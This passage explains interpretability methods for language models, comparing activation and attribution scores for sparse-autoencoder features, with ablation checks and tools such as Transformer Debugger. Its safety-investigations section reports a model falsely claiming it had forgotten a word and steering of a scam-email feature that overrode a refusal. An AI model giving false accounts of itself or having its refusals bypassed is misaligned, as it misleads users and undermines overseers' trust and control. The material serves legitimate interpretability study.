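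Blocking pre-caching also hurt small models trained on children's stories, raising their average loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes could still detect parts of speech and grammatical roles in these models about as well as before, so the models don't seem to need pre-caching for simple grammar. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the story. In the middle layers, this feature came more from pre-caching than from direct learning.

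A model of the board game Othello also gave evidence for circuit sharing. Some squares do not affect which moves are legal next. For these squares, the influence of direct learning was not clearly different from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both had a positive influence. The model represented these squares, but less accurately than the squares that mattered for the next move.

### Immediate and later effects in Gemma 2

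Measuring these influences requires training the model twice, which is too expensive for a large model. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues therefore used ablation. They took the texts on which a feature was most active, set it to zero at the token where it peaked, and measured how much the predictions for the next token and about ten more tokens changed. They then calculated

$$Q = \frac{D_2 + D_3 + \dots + D_n}{D_1},$$

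where $D_1$ is the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions of the immediate next token, and $D_2$ to $D_n$ are the same measure for the tokens after it. Under some simplifying assumptions, $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-caching to direct learning near the end of training. It says nothing about earlier stages of training.

The dictionary had 16,384 features at layer 15. The researchers left out features whose removal barely changed any predictions and averaged $Q$ over several texts for each of the remaining 14,565. These averages ranged from 0.002 to 13,711.

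| Description of the feature | $Q$ |
|---|---|
| HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets | 0.002 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
| Events or gatherings | 0.227 |
| Legal prohibitions and restrictions | 0.852 |
| Colons or punctuation marks | 757 |
| Software usage rights and licensing terms | 1,854 |
| Class and method definitions in code | 13,711 |

With about ten later predictions, a $Q$ of 1 means that removing the feature changed each of them, on average, a tenth as much as it changed the next-token prediction. At a $Q$ of about 10, the average change in a later prediction is as large as the change in the next-token prediction.

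Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were unusually common at both ends of the distribution. The researchers fitted a log-normal curve to these formal features and another to the rest, and found spreads of 1.63 and 1.23. If the curves fit well, about two-thirds of the formal features have a $Q$ within a factor of 5.1 of their group's median. For the other features, the factor is 3.4. (A language model sorted the features into the two groups from their descriptions, so some are probably in the wrong one.)

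Rofin and colleagues suggest that models need pre-caching to keep track of formal structure, such as the nesting of code. $Q$ could also be high on code because code is very predictable. When the next token is almost certain, removing one feature can hardly change its probability, so $Q$ will be high even if the feature has only a modest effect on later tokens. The largest values must come from tiny denominators. If the later changes add up to 0.1, a $Q$ of 10,000 requires an immediate change of 0.00001. A single text with so small a change can dominate a feature's average.

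On either explanation, a feature can be at its most active and have almost no effect on the next token. An analyst can still find its effect on a later token by computing attribution for that token, because the gradient then reaches the feature's position through attention. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's scores include such effects automatically because they are computed from the log-loss of a whole completion.

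A feature that helps with later tokens doesn't necessarily represent what those tokens will be. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the layer's vectors. Features with a high $Q$ contributed less to these maps than features with a low one. They conclude that a model's vectors contain hints about future tokens mainly because neighbouring positions need similar information, rather than because the model plans. This is compatible with the "accountant" features in Qwen-3 14B. Those features represent a future word but also affect the immediate choice of "an", so they wouldn't necessarily have a high $Q$.

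### Reading a feature's role from the weights

In *Beyond Activation Patterns*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied what features do. They multiplied each feature's vectors by the weights the feature interacts with, without running any text through the model.

| Feature's vector | Weights it is multiplied by | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Vectors of the input tokens | Which input tokens activate the feature |
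| Decoder | Weights that produce the logits | Which output tokens the feature promotes |
| Decoder | Query weights of the next layer | What the feature makes its position look for |
| Decoder | Key weights of the next layer | Which later positions will attend to it |

The projection onto output tokens is the logit lens. The query and key projections are the weight part of the attention-score formula given earlier, without the activations.

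Liu and Deng then asked how many features promote a recognisable set of output tokens. They counted a feature if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B met these criteria. In the 9B model, the share ranged from 50% with the loosest cut-offs to 10% with the strictest.

The pattern across layers was more stable. In Gemma, features with clear output tokens were common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, their share rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than 60% in the last. Many of Llama's early features matched input tokens instead. Such a feature can be strongly active because the model has just read a matching token, even though the feature's decoder vector promotes no particular word. Liu and Deng attribute the difference between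 the models to Gemma using the same matrix for input and output tokens, while Llama uses separate ones.

To check the output projections, they removed features with clear output tokens at the point where each was most active. This changed the logit of each feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing comparison features with no clear output tokens changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.12.

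This supports the projections, but the comparison favours the tested features. The measured logit belongs to a token that the tested feature, but not the comparison feature, was expected to promote. The choice of token can't explain the whole gap, because the changes in the full set of probabilities were also much larger for the tested features. Liu and Deng also matched the comparison features by decoder vector length and required only that they be active at the same position. The tested features were at their peak activation, so they were probably more active. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the effects of two equally active features can differ.

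### Features that redirect attention

If most features don't clearly promote particular words, some may work through attention. Liu and Deng simulated how the features in a dictionary would attend to one another and looked for two roles. A query specialist puts more than 95% of its attention on ten other features (or itself) in at least one attention head. A key hub receives an average of more than 25% of the attention of each of its ten strongest queries in at least one head.

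By these definitions, 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B were query specialists and 6% were key hubs. In Llama 3.1 8B, 10% were query specialists and less than 1% were key hubs. The simulation is artificial because each feature competes with every other feature in the dictionary, whereas only a small fraction are active in a real run. Llama's dictionaries were twice as large, so each feature had more competitors, which may explain part of the difference.

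Ablation confirmed that the selected features affect attention. In 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing a comparison feature did. For key hubs, the range was 88% to 98%, but the effects were small. Attention to the hub, averaged over all later positions, changed by a median of less than 0.3 percentage points. The doubt about unequal activations applies here too. Neither test measured whether the change in attention affected the next token.

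An invented example shows how it could. Suppose that an attention head at the final position can attend to either of two earlier positions. Information from one of them adds 3 to the logit difference between "Sacramento" and "Albany", and information from the other subtracts 3. A feature at the final position has no direct effect on either logit, but each unit of its activation $f$ raises the attention score of the helpful position by 1 compared with the other. If the head would otherwise divide its attention equally, its contribution to the logit difference is

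$$y = 3p - 3(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}},$$

where $p$ is the share of attention on the helpful position.

| Activation | Attribution with frozen attention | Attribution with the full gradient | Drop in $y$ under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.26 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.003 | 3.00 |

Projecting this feature onto output tokens would show nothing, because the feature promotes neither city. Attribution with frozen attention, as in a standard attribution graph, also misses it. The full gradient passes through the attention pattern, so it detects the feature at an activation of 2, but it underestimates the effect by almost half.

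At an activation of 10, the head already places more than 99.99% of its attention on the helpful position. Slightly weakening the feature would change almost nothing, so the full gradient is close to zero, even though ablating the feature removes the whole contribution of 3. This is the saturation problem again, and here it makes the more active feature look less important. Integrated gradients from zero would recover the full effect.

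A full gradient of zero can also be correct. If both positions supplied the same information about the two cities, it would not matter which one the head attended to. The feature would also have no effect through attention if it raised the attention scores of all positions equally, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

### "Reasoning" features that respond to particular words

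Sometimes an active feature seems to have too little effect only because its name leads analysts to expect the wrong effect. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that analysts might call "reasoning" features because they are more active on written-out reasoning than on other text.

They compared 1,000 samples of reasoning with 1,000 samples of general web text and kept the 100 features whose peak activations differed most. They repeated this in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In the main experiments, the average activation of these features was 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations higher on reasoning than on web text.

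Next, they found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, although the text still contained no reasoning. This range includes weak responses, and they counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features responded strongly, by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

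The test shows that a feature's activation on reasoning text is weak evidence that the feature is connected to reasoning. It doesn't rule out a connection, because a feature that responds to "wait" might also respond to reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also tested 248 features that the inserted words had not activated. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature responded to, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. The researchers found counterexamples of both types for every feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". This test is demanding, because a feature that responds to only some ways of expressing an argument could fail it and still contribute to the model's reasoning.

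A simplified calculation suggests why SAEs might favour recurring words. Suppose every passage of reasoning contains the same cue, with a strength of 1 in its own direction. The rest of the content also has a length of about 1, but it varies over 100 other directions, so its typical strength in each is 0.1. If the sparsity penalty lowers every activation by 0.2 and sets those below 0.2 to zero, the cue keeps an activation of 0.8. By the paper's formula, the other 100 features together keep on average at most about 5% of the varied content's squared length.

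The calculation assumes a perfect dictionary and doesn't cover how an SAE learns its features. In a real SAE, anything the sparse features don't capture is left in the reconstruction error, so an analyst who finds that the "reasoning" features have little effect on an answer should also check how much of the answer is attributed to the error.

In a small steering test, Ma and colleagues strengthened three features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. None improved accuracy on competition mathematics or difficult science questions. Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal or negative, but strengthening one feature cut the science score from 37.9% to 13.6%. That is below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so the steering probably stopped the model from answering properly.

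These experiments fit the earlier finding that, in a distilled reasoning model, features for formatting and hesitation affected the prediction of "Wait" more than the number the model had just calculated did. A feature that responds to "wait" may strongly affect the words that usually follow it but hardly affect the answer to the problem. If the feature is labeled "reasoning", its low attribution for the answer looks like a contradiction.

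### Describing features by their outputs

One way to avoid such labels is to look at what a feature promotes as well as what activates it. In an example from Liu and Deng, the texts that activate a feature suggest genetics statistics, but its weights promote the word "among". GPT-4o mini described the feature from the texts, and Liu and Deng consider its description superficial because it misses what the feature does.

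The two findings may well be related, since reports on genetics often compare how common something is among different groups. But an analyst who knew only the first would expect the feature to help predict a gene's name. If the feature mainly promotes "among", it could be very active just before a gene's name and have almost no attribution for that name, yet rank near the top by attribution where "among" is a likely next word.

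*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) had already used output tokens to improve the descriptions that language models write. According to Liu and Deng, Gur-Arieh et al. relied on the output projection because projecting onto input tokens had scored lower, even in models that use the same matrix for both. The results for Llama suggest that this choice would leave many early features without a useful description.

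Output tokens can also be misleading, because the projection covers only the feature's direct effect on the logits. The feature in the "Sacramento" example works entirely through attention, so its top tokens would be meaningless. A description based on steering can include indirect effects. In the AxBench experiment described earlier, choosing features using descriptions based on both activating texts and steering gave better results than using the output score alone. This supports combining activating texts with steering, at least for choosing features to steer with.

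### Unused features and missed effects

When a strongly active feature has an attribution close to zero, the model may not have used it for this token, or the analyst may have chosen an output or a method that doesn't capture its influence. The analyst can often distinguish these cases by ablating the feature, if they let the attention patterns change and record more than one logit difference.

| Result of ablating the feature | Likely explanation |
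|---|---|
| No change in the next token's probabilities or in later predictions | The model didn't use the feature here, or another feature did the same job |
| A change only in later predictions | The feature helps with later tokens |
| A change in the next token's probabilities but not in the logit difference | The comparison token hid the effect |
| A change in the logit difference | Attribution missed the effect, for example because attention was frozen or saturated |

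For example, the capital-cities feature described earlier raises "Sacramento" and "Albany" equally, so comparing the two tokens would hide its effect. The KL divergence for the next token would still show the effect, because removing the feature makes both tokens less likely.

The first row of the table is the hardest to interpret. Removing the feature together with others that respond to similar text can reveal a duplicate, but only if the analyst picks the right ones. The feature may also affect tokens beyond the ten or so that Rofin and colleagues checked. For example, a licensing notice at the top of a file could affect a sentence hundreds of tokens later. Evidence that the model didn't use a feature for the next token is therefore much easier to get than evidence that it never used the feature.

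## How analysts interpret disagreement between the scores

When the two scores disagree about a feature, several explanations usually fit, and the analyst has to rule most of them out. Disagreement is common. Across all the active features in their two Claude 3 Sonnet case studies, Templeton and colleagues found that ablation effect had a correlation of only 0.12 with activation, compared with 0.81 with attribution. A straight-line fit to activation would therefore account for only about 1% of the variation in ablation effects.

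Analysts still need activations because they usually name a feature based on the texts that activate it most. With attribution scores alone, they would have a good list of influential features but little idea what those features represent.

### Tools that show both kinds of evidence

*Transformer Debugger* (Mossing, Bills and colleagues), a tool OpenAI released in 2024, divides the work in this way. It is meant to help users investigate why a small language model output token A instead of token B. The tool finds neurons, attention heads and SAE features that contribute to the choice, and shows an automatically written description of what activates each one most. Users can then trace the connections between components, or change one while the model runs and see the effect on the output.

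Its measure of contribution is narrower than the attribution score described earlier. The source file *neuron_explainer/activations/derived_scalars/direct_effects.py* defines a feature's "direct effect" as its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with a gradient. The formula is the same, but the gradient is taken at the residual stream immediately before the chosen output. When the output is a logit difference, that point comes after the last layer, so the score leaves out the feature's effects through the layers in between.

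Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, and each unit directly adds 0.1 to the logit difference. Each unit also strengthens a later neuron, which adds another 0.5. The direct effect is 0.4, while the ordinary attribution score is 2.4. A user who mistook the direct effect for the feature's whole influence would miss five-sixths of it. The tool can also calculate direct effects on a component inside the model, so the user could choose the later neuron as the target and see how the feature affects it.

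The tool works with GPT-2 models and dictionaries trained on them. Its developers had last changed the code in June 2024, according to *openai/transformer-debugger*, a spring 2025 catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms.

Monitor, which the non-profit laboratory Transluce released in October 2024, displays neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and lets the user rank them by activation or by attribution. In Transluce's best-known demonstration, the model wrongly said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Some of the neurons involved respond to the September 11 attacks and others to Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. When Transluce switched such neurons off, the model gave the right answer.

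The Bible explanation is plausible, but a changed answer is only weak evidence for it. The question has only two sensible answers, so any damage to the model that makes the wrong one less likely may produce the right one. To learn how much the Bible neurons in particular matter, analysts would have to compare them with other neurons of similar activation over many pairs of numbers. Attribution is especially useful in a tool that works with neurons, because a high activation is less informative for a neuron than for a sparse feature. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which is a good reason to apply attribution to neurons.

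In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) announced that Neuronpedia users could generate attribution graphs for their own prompts. The update also introduced a method of describing features that takes into account the tokens a feature promotes. Lin reports that this method is better at recognising features whose role is to produce a particular next token. Better descriptions remove some disagreements between the scores, because a feature named "say Austin" has an obvious reason to score high just before "Austin", whatever texts activate it.

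For one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, users can also generate graphs that include sparse attention components. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* credits these to the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. In an ordinary graph, a feature that acts by redirecting attention can appear to have no effect. Analysts can look for its influence in the new components and view the attention patterns on the texts that activate each one.

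Neuronpedia describes attribution graphs as hypotheses about circuits, which researchers can validate and refine with interventions.

### Evidence in safety investigations

Safety investigations differ in how they find a feature and whether they then test its effect. *Scaling Monosemanticity* contains three such investigations, which support quite different conclusions.

Templeton and colleagues relied mostly on activation to select features when they asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself, such as how it felt and what was going on in its head. They kept the features that were most active across these questions and discarded any that were also active when they asked about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, for being trapped, and for an AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity.

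Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing alarming conclusions from that list. They suggest that the model may use a feature for dangerous AI when it explains that it was trained to be harmless. The weather question shows that the features have something to do with the subject, but not which words they made more likely. An attribution score for a particular word in the reply would at least narrow this down.

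Researchers did test one related feature, which responds to dialogue and to the notion of an assistant. When they held its activation at minus two times its maximum, the model introduced itself as a person instead of an AI. This is evidence that the feature's direction can affect how the model presents itself, but it isn't evidence about the effects of the features for ghosts or dangerous AI.

In the second investigation, the researchers asked the model to forget a word. It can't do this, but it replied that it had. Among the features active just before the reply, the researchers noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they held this feature at twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Strengthening a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate reply.

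The conflict feature was active when the model made the false claim, but the steering result suggests that it did not contribute to the claim. If strengthening the feature leads to an honest answer, its natural activation may already have been pushing weakly towards honesty, in which case its attribution for the false claim would be negative. It may also have had no effect until the researchers raised it far above its usual level. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by ablating the feature at its natural strength, which should make the false claim more likely in the first case and hardly change its likelihood in the second.

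In the third investigation, the prompt asked how to synthesise methamphetamine, and the model's reply had begun with "I". Templeton and colleagues ranked the features by their attribution for "cannot" as the next word. The top feature responds to descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

This makes sense as a cause of a refusal, and the feature's name closely matches the behaviour. But the result rests on attribution alone. Templeton and colleagues don't give the feature's rank by activation or report how removing it affected the refusal. They also don't name a comparison token here, although they do for the case studies. The choice would matter a good deal, because comparing "cannot" with "can" would help explain why the model refused, while comparing it with "apologize" would help explain why it refused in those words. A feature for harmful content might score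 high in the first comparison and near zero in the second.

The analyst also can't infer the direction of a feature's effect from its subject. Another of the study's features responds to scam emails. The model normally refused a request to write one, but it complied when this feature was set to ten times its maximum activation. So one feature for harmful content apparently supports refusal, while another overcomes it when greatly strengthened. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because one concerns a natural activation and the other an artificial one, but they show why an analyst needs the sign of the attribution score.

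Analysts also have reason to be careful with feature names in these cases, because the texts used to describe the features came from the web and similar public collections and included none of the conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. A name that fits a forum post about drugs may not describe what the same feature does at the start of an assistant's reply.

OpenAI's later search for the "provocative" feature added steering in both directions after attribution, but it did not ablate the feature on the original prompts.

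### Five patterns and how to check them

The table lists the main combinations of scores on a single prompt. Researchers have used most of the checks in the table, but the pairing of checks with combinations is inferred from their experiments and is not an established protocol.

| Pattern | Competing explanations | Checks that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| High activation, high attribution | The feature supports this answer in particular; it supports any answer of the same type; the gradient overestimates its effect | Another comparison token; single ablation; a control prompt |
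| High activation, low attribution | The model didn't use it for this choice; its effect is saturated; another feature duplicates it; it serves later tokens; the model used it before this layer | Single ablation and integrated gradients; joint ablation; later tokens; an earlier layer |
| Low activation, high attribution | It represents a small but important step; the gradient overestimates its effect; its name is wrong at this strength | Single ablation; texts with similar activation; a control prompt |
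| Negative attribution | It opposes the answer; it supports both tokens but the comparison token more; it cancels another feature | Each logit against the average of all logits; single and joint ablation |
| Inactive, large gradient | It could change the output but played no part; something suppressed it, and its absence mattered | Its usual activation, or that on a control prompt, as the reference value; ablation of features that might suppress it |

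Both scores can be high, as in the first pattern, for a feature that supports any answer of the same type, such as any capital city. Analysts are least likely to question this pattern because it seems to need no explanation.

When a strongly active feature has low attribution, ablating it alone is the natural first step because the result narrows down the explanations. If ablation has a large effect, the attribution score was wrong, probably because of saturation, and integrated gradients should give a higher score. Templeton and colleagues also suggest a variant of attribution called AtP\* for saturation in the attention patterns. If ablation has little effect, a better gradient won't help, and the analyst has to look for duplicate features, effects on later tokens, or an earlier use of the same information.

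When a feature has high attribution but low activation, the analyst needs to compare its activation with its own maximum. An activation ranking compares features with one another, and some features reach much higher values than others. A feature that ranks 70th could still be close to its own maximum, in which case its name is probably reliable. If it is at 2% of its maximum, the analyst should read passages with similarly weak activation before using the name.

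Current dictionaries may contain too few features that activate weakly but strongly influence the output. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that ordinary SAE training tends to neglect these features because it considers only activations. They propose using gradients in training as well. An analyst who finds no such features in an ordinary dictionary should therefore check the attribution of the reconstruction error before concluding that there were none.

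A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that the feature made the answer less likely. If a feature raises the logit of "Sacramento" by 1 and that of "Albany" by 2.5, both measured against the average token, its attribution for the difference is −1.5. Removing the feature would increase the lead of "Sacramento" over "Albany", but could still lower the probability of "Sacramento" by making a capital less likely as the next word, so calling it a feature "against Sacramento" would be misleading. Reporting the two scores separately, as 1 and 2.5, avoids this mistake and takes almost no extra work.

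A feature's attribution score and ablation effect can also have opposite signs if later layers compensate for more than the feature contributed. In that case both may be correct, because they measure different things.

Ordinary ablation has no effect on an inactive feature, even one with a large gradient, so the analyst has to ask what value the feature would normally have had. If the feature is almost never active on similar prompts, the large gradient shows only that it might be useful for steering. If it is usually active on them, the analyst needs to explain why it is inactive here, as with the "can't answer" features that were off when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the question about Michael Jordan.

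### Applying the checks to the word "alone"

In the prompt about John, who wants to be alone, the feature for the word "alone" had high activation but lower attribution. With start-of-sequence features excluded, it ranked third by average activation, but by attribution it ranked below the features for sadness and for wanting to be alone.

Templeton and colleagues already did the first check when they ablated every active feature. The "alone" feature mattered less than the other two by both attribution and ablation. There is no sign of a serious gradient error, so integrated gradients would be a low priority. The published study does not include the steps that follow.

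Analysts check the comparison token next, since changing it requires no new intervention. "Happy" may be a poor choice for this feature, because the word "alone" might make "lonely" more likely while barely changing the probabilities of "sad" and "happy". The researchers could check this in the existing ablation results if they had kept the full set of next-token probabilities. A large change in the probability of "lonely" would mean that the feature helps to predict John's feelings but not the distinction that the scores measured.

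If the probabilities hardly change, the most likely remaining explanation is that the feature for the word overlaps with the broader feature for wanting to be alone. Analysts can test this with joint ablation, which removes both features at once. Suppose that removing only the broader feature lowers the logit difference by 1.0 and removing only the feature for the word lowers it by 0.2. If removing both lowers it by about 1.2, that would suggest that they contribute separately. If removing both lowers it by 1.8, that would mean that each feature partly compensates when only the other is removed, and that the low score for the word understated its role.

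A control prompt can also test whether the model needs the word "alone" to prefer "sad". John could instead say "I need some time to myself right now", which means much the same thing. If the model still prefers "sad" by a similar margin, the word isn't necessary for that preference. The model may still have used "alone" in the original sentence, so this control can't replace the joint ablation.

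The last possibility is that, by the middle of the model, attention has already copied the information from "alone" to the later words "John feels", where the sadness feature is active. Removing the original feature at the middle layer would then come too late. To find out, the researchers could use a dictionary for an earlier layer. Without a dictionary, they could replace the whole vector at "alone", one layer at a time, with the vector from a prompt in which John wants to be "outside". If replacing the vector changes the preference for "sad" at early layers but not at the middle one, the model had already passed the information on by the middle layer.

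How many tests are needed depends on the claim. The single ablation is enough to show whether this feature, at this layer, had a large separate effect on "sad" over "happy", because it measures exactly that. The claim that the model made little use of the feature for this choice also needs the joint ablation. The stronger claim that the model did not use the word "alone" needs tests at earlier layers too. If the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects and no other token is affected, further tests with more distant features would be hard to justify, because there are thousands of possible combinations and failing to find an overlap in some of them would add very little.

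### Too many chances to find a good story

Analysts can change the comparison token or layer to diagnose a disagreement between the scores, but this flexibility also makes it easy to explain the disagreement away. Each change produces another list of features, and people are good at finding sense in a list. An analyst who keeps trying until the top features look like steps of reasoning has arguably learned little about the model.

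Some simple arithmetic shows how serious this could be. Suppose that a ranking with no real connection to the model's reasoning has a 10% chance of looking convincing. An analyst who tries three comparison tokens at each of four layers gets twelve rankings. If these were independent, the chance that at least one would look convincing is

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72.$$

Rankings of the same prompt are far from independent, so the true chance would be lower, but it could still be several times the original 10%. Interactive tools increase the risk. Transformer Debugger, for example, is advertised as allowing rapid exploration without writing code, which helps analysts find ideas but also makes it easy to lose count of the ones that failed.

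Lindsey and colleagues say that only about a quarter of their prompts gave satisfying insight. This disclosure helps readers, because someone who had seen only the Dallas diagram might otherwise expect equally clear results from most prompts.

Analysts can reasonably try several comparison tokens, since each can help answer a different question. This becomes a problem when they choose the question after seeing the features. They can guard against this by setting a rule before running the attribution, such as always using the model's most likely alternative of the same type, as "Albany" was for "Sacramento". They can also use the average of all the logits as a second, fixed comparison on every prompt.

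Reporting the scores against every alternative token tried also helps. In an invented example, one feature raises "Sacramento" by 2.0 over "Albany", 1.8 over "Austin" and 1.9 over "Phoenix". A second feature raises it by 1.5, 0.1 and 0 over the same tokens. Both features seem to support "Sacramento" if it is compared only with "Albany". The other comparisons suggest that the second feature merely opposes "Albany", perhaps because it carries information that rules out New York.

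The rule for layers is slightly different. A step of reasoning may be visible at only one layer, so a feature that disappears at the next isn't necessarily an accident. But analysts should say how many layers they examined and test the layer they chose on new prompts of the same kind. For example, the advantage that Tiwari and colleagues found for shared features shrank when they tested it on statements they hadn't used for the ranking.

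When naming features, a person who already knows the answer is also likely to read "California" into a vague collection of passages. The automatic descriptions in Neuronpedia and Transformer Debugger reduce this risk because a program usually writes them from other texts, before anyone has asked about the prompt. The risk remains because analysts still decide which features to group together and what to call the group.

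The most demanding safeguard is to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Before running a control prompt or an intervention, the analyst writes down which results to expect. For a control prompt, this means listing which features should keep their influence and which should lose it, as one could have done for the question about Kobe Bryant's rival team. For an intervention, "removing this feature will make the model answer with another state's capital" is much less likely to come true by luck than "removing this feature will change the answer". For the refusal feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an analyst could predict that removing it will make the model more willing to answer the question about methamphetamine but won't affect its refusal to reveal a stranger's address. If both refusals weakened, the feature would have a more general role than the texts that activate it most strongly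 suggest, and if neither did, the high attribution for "cannot" would need another explanation.
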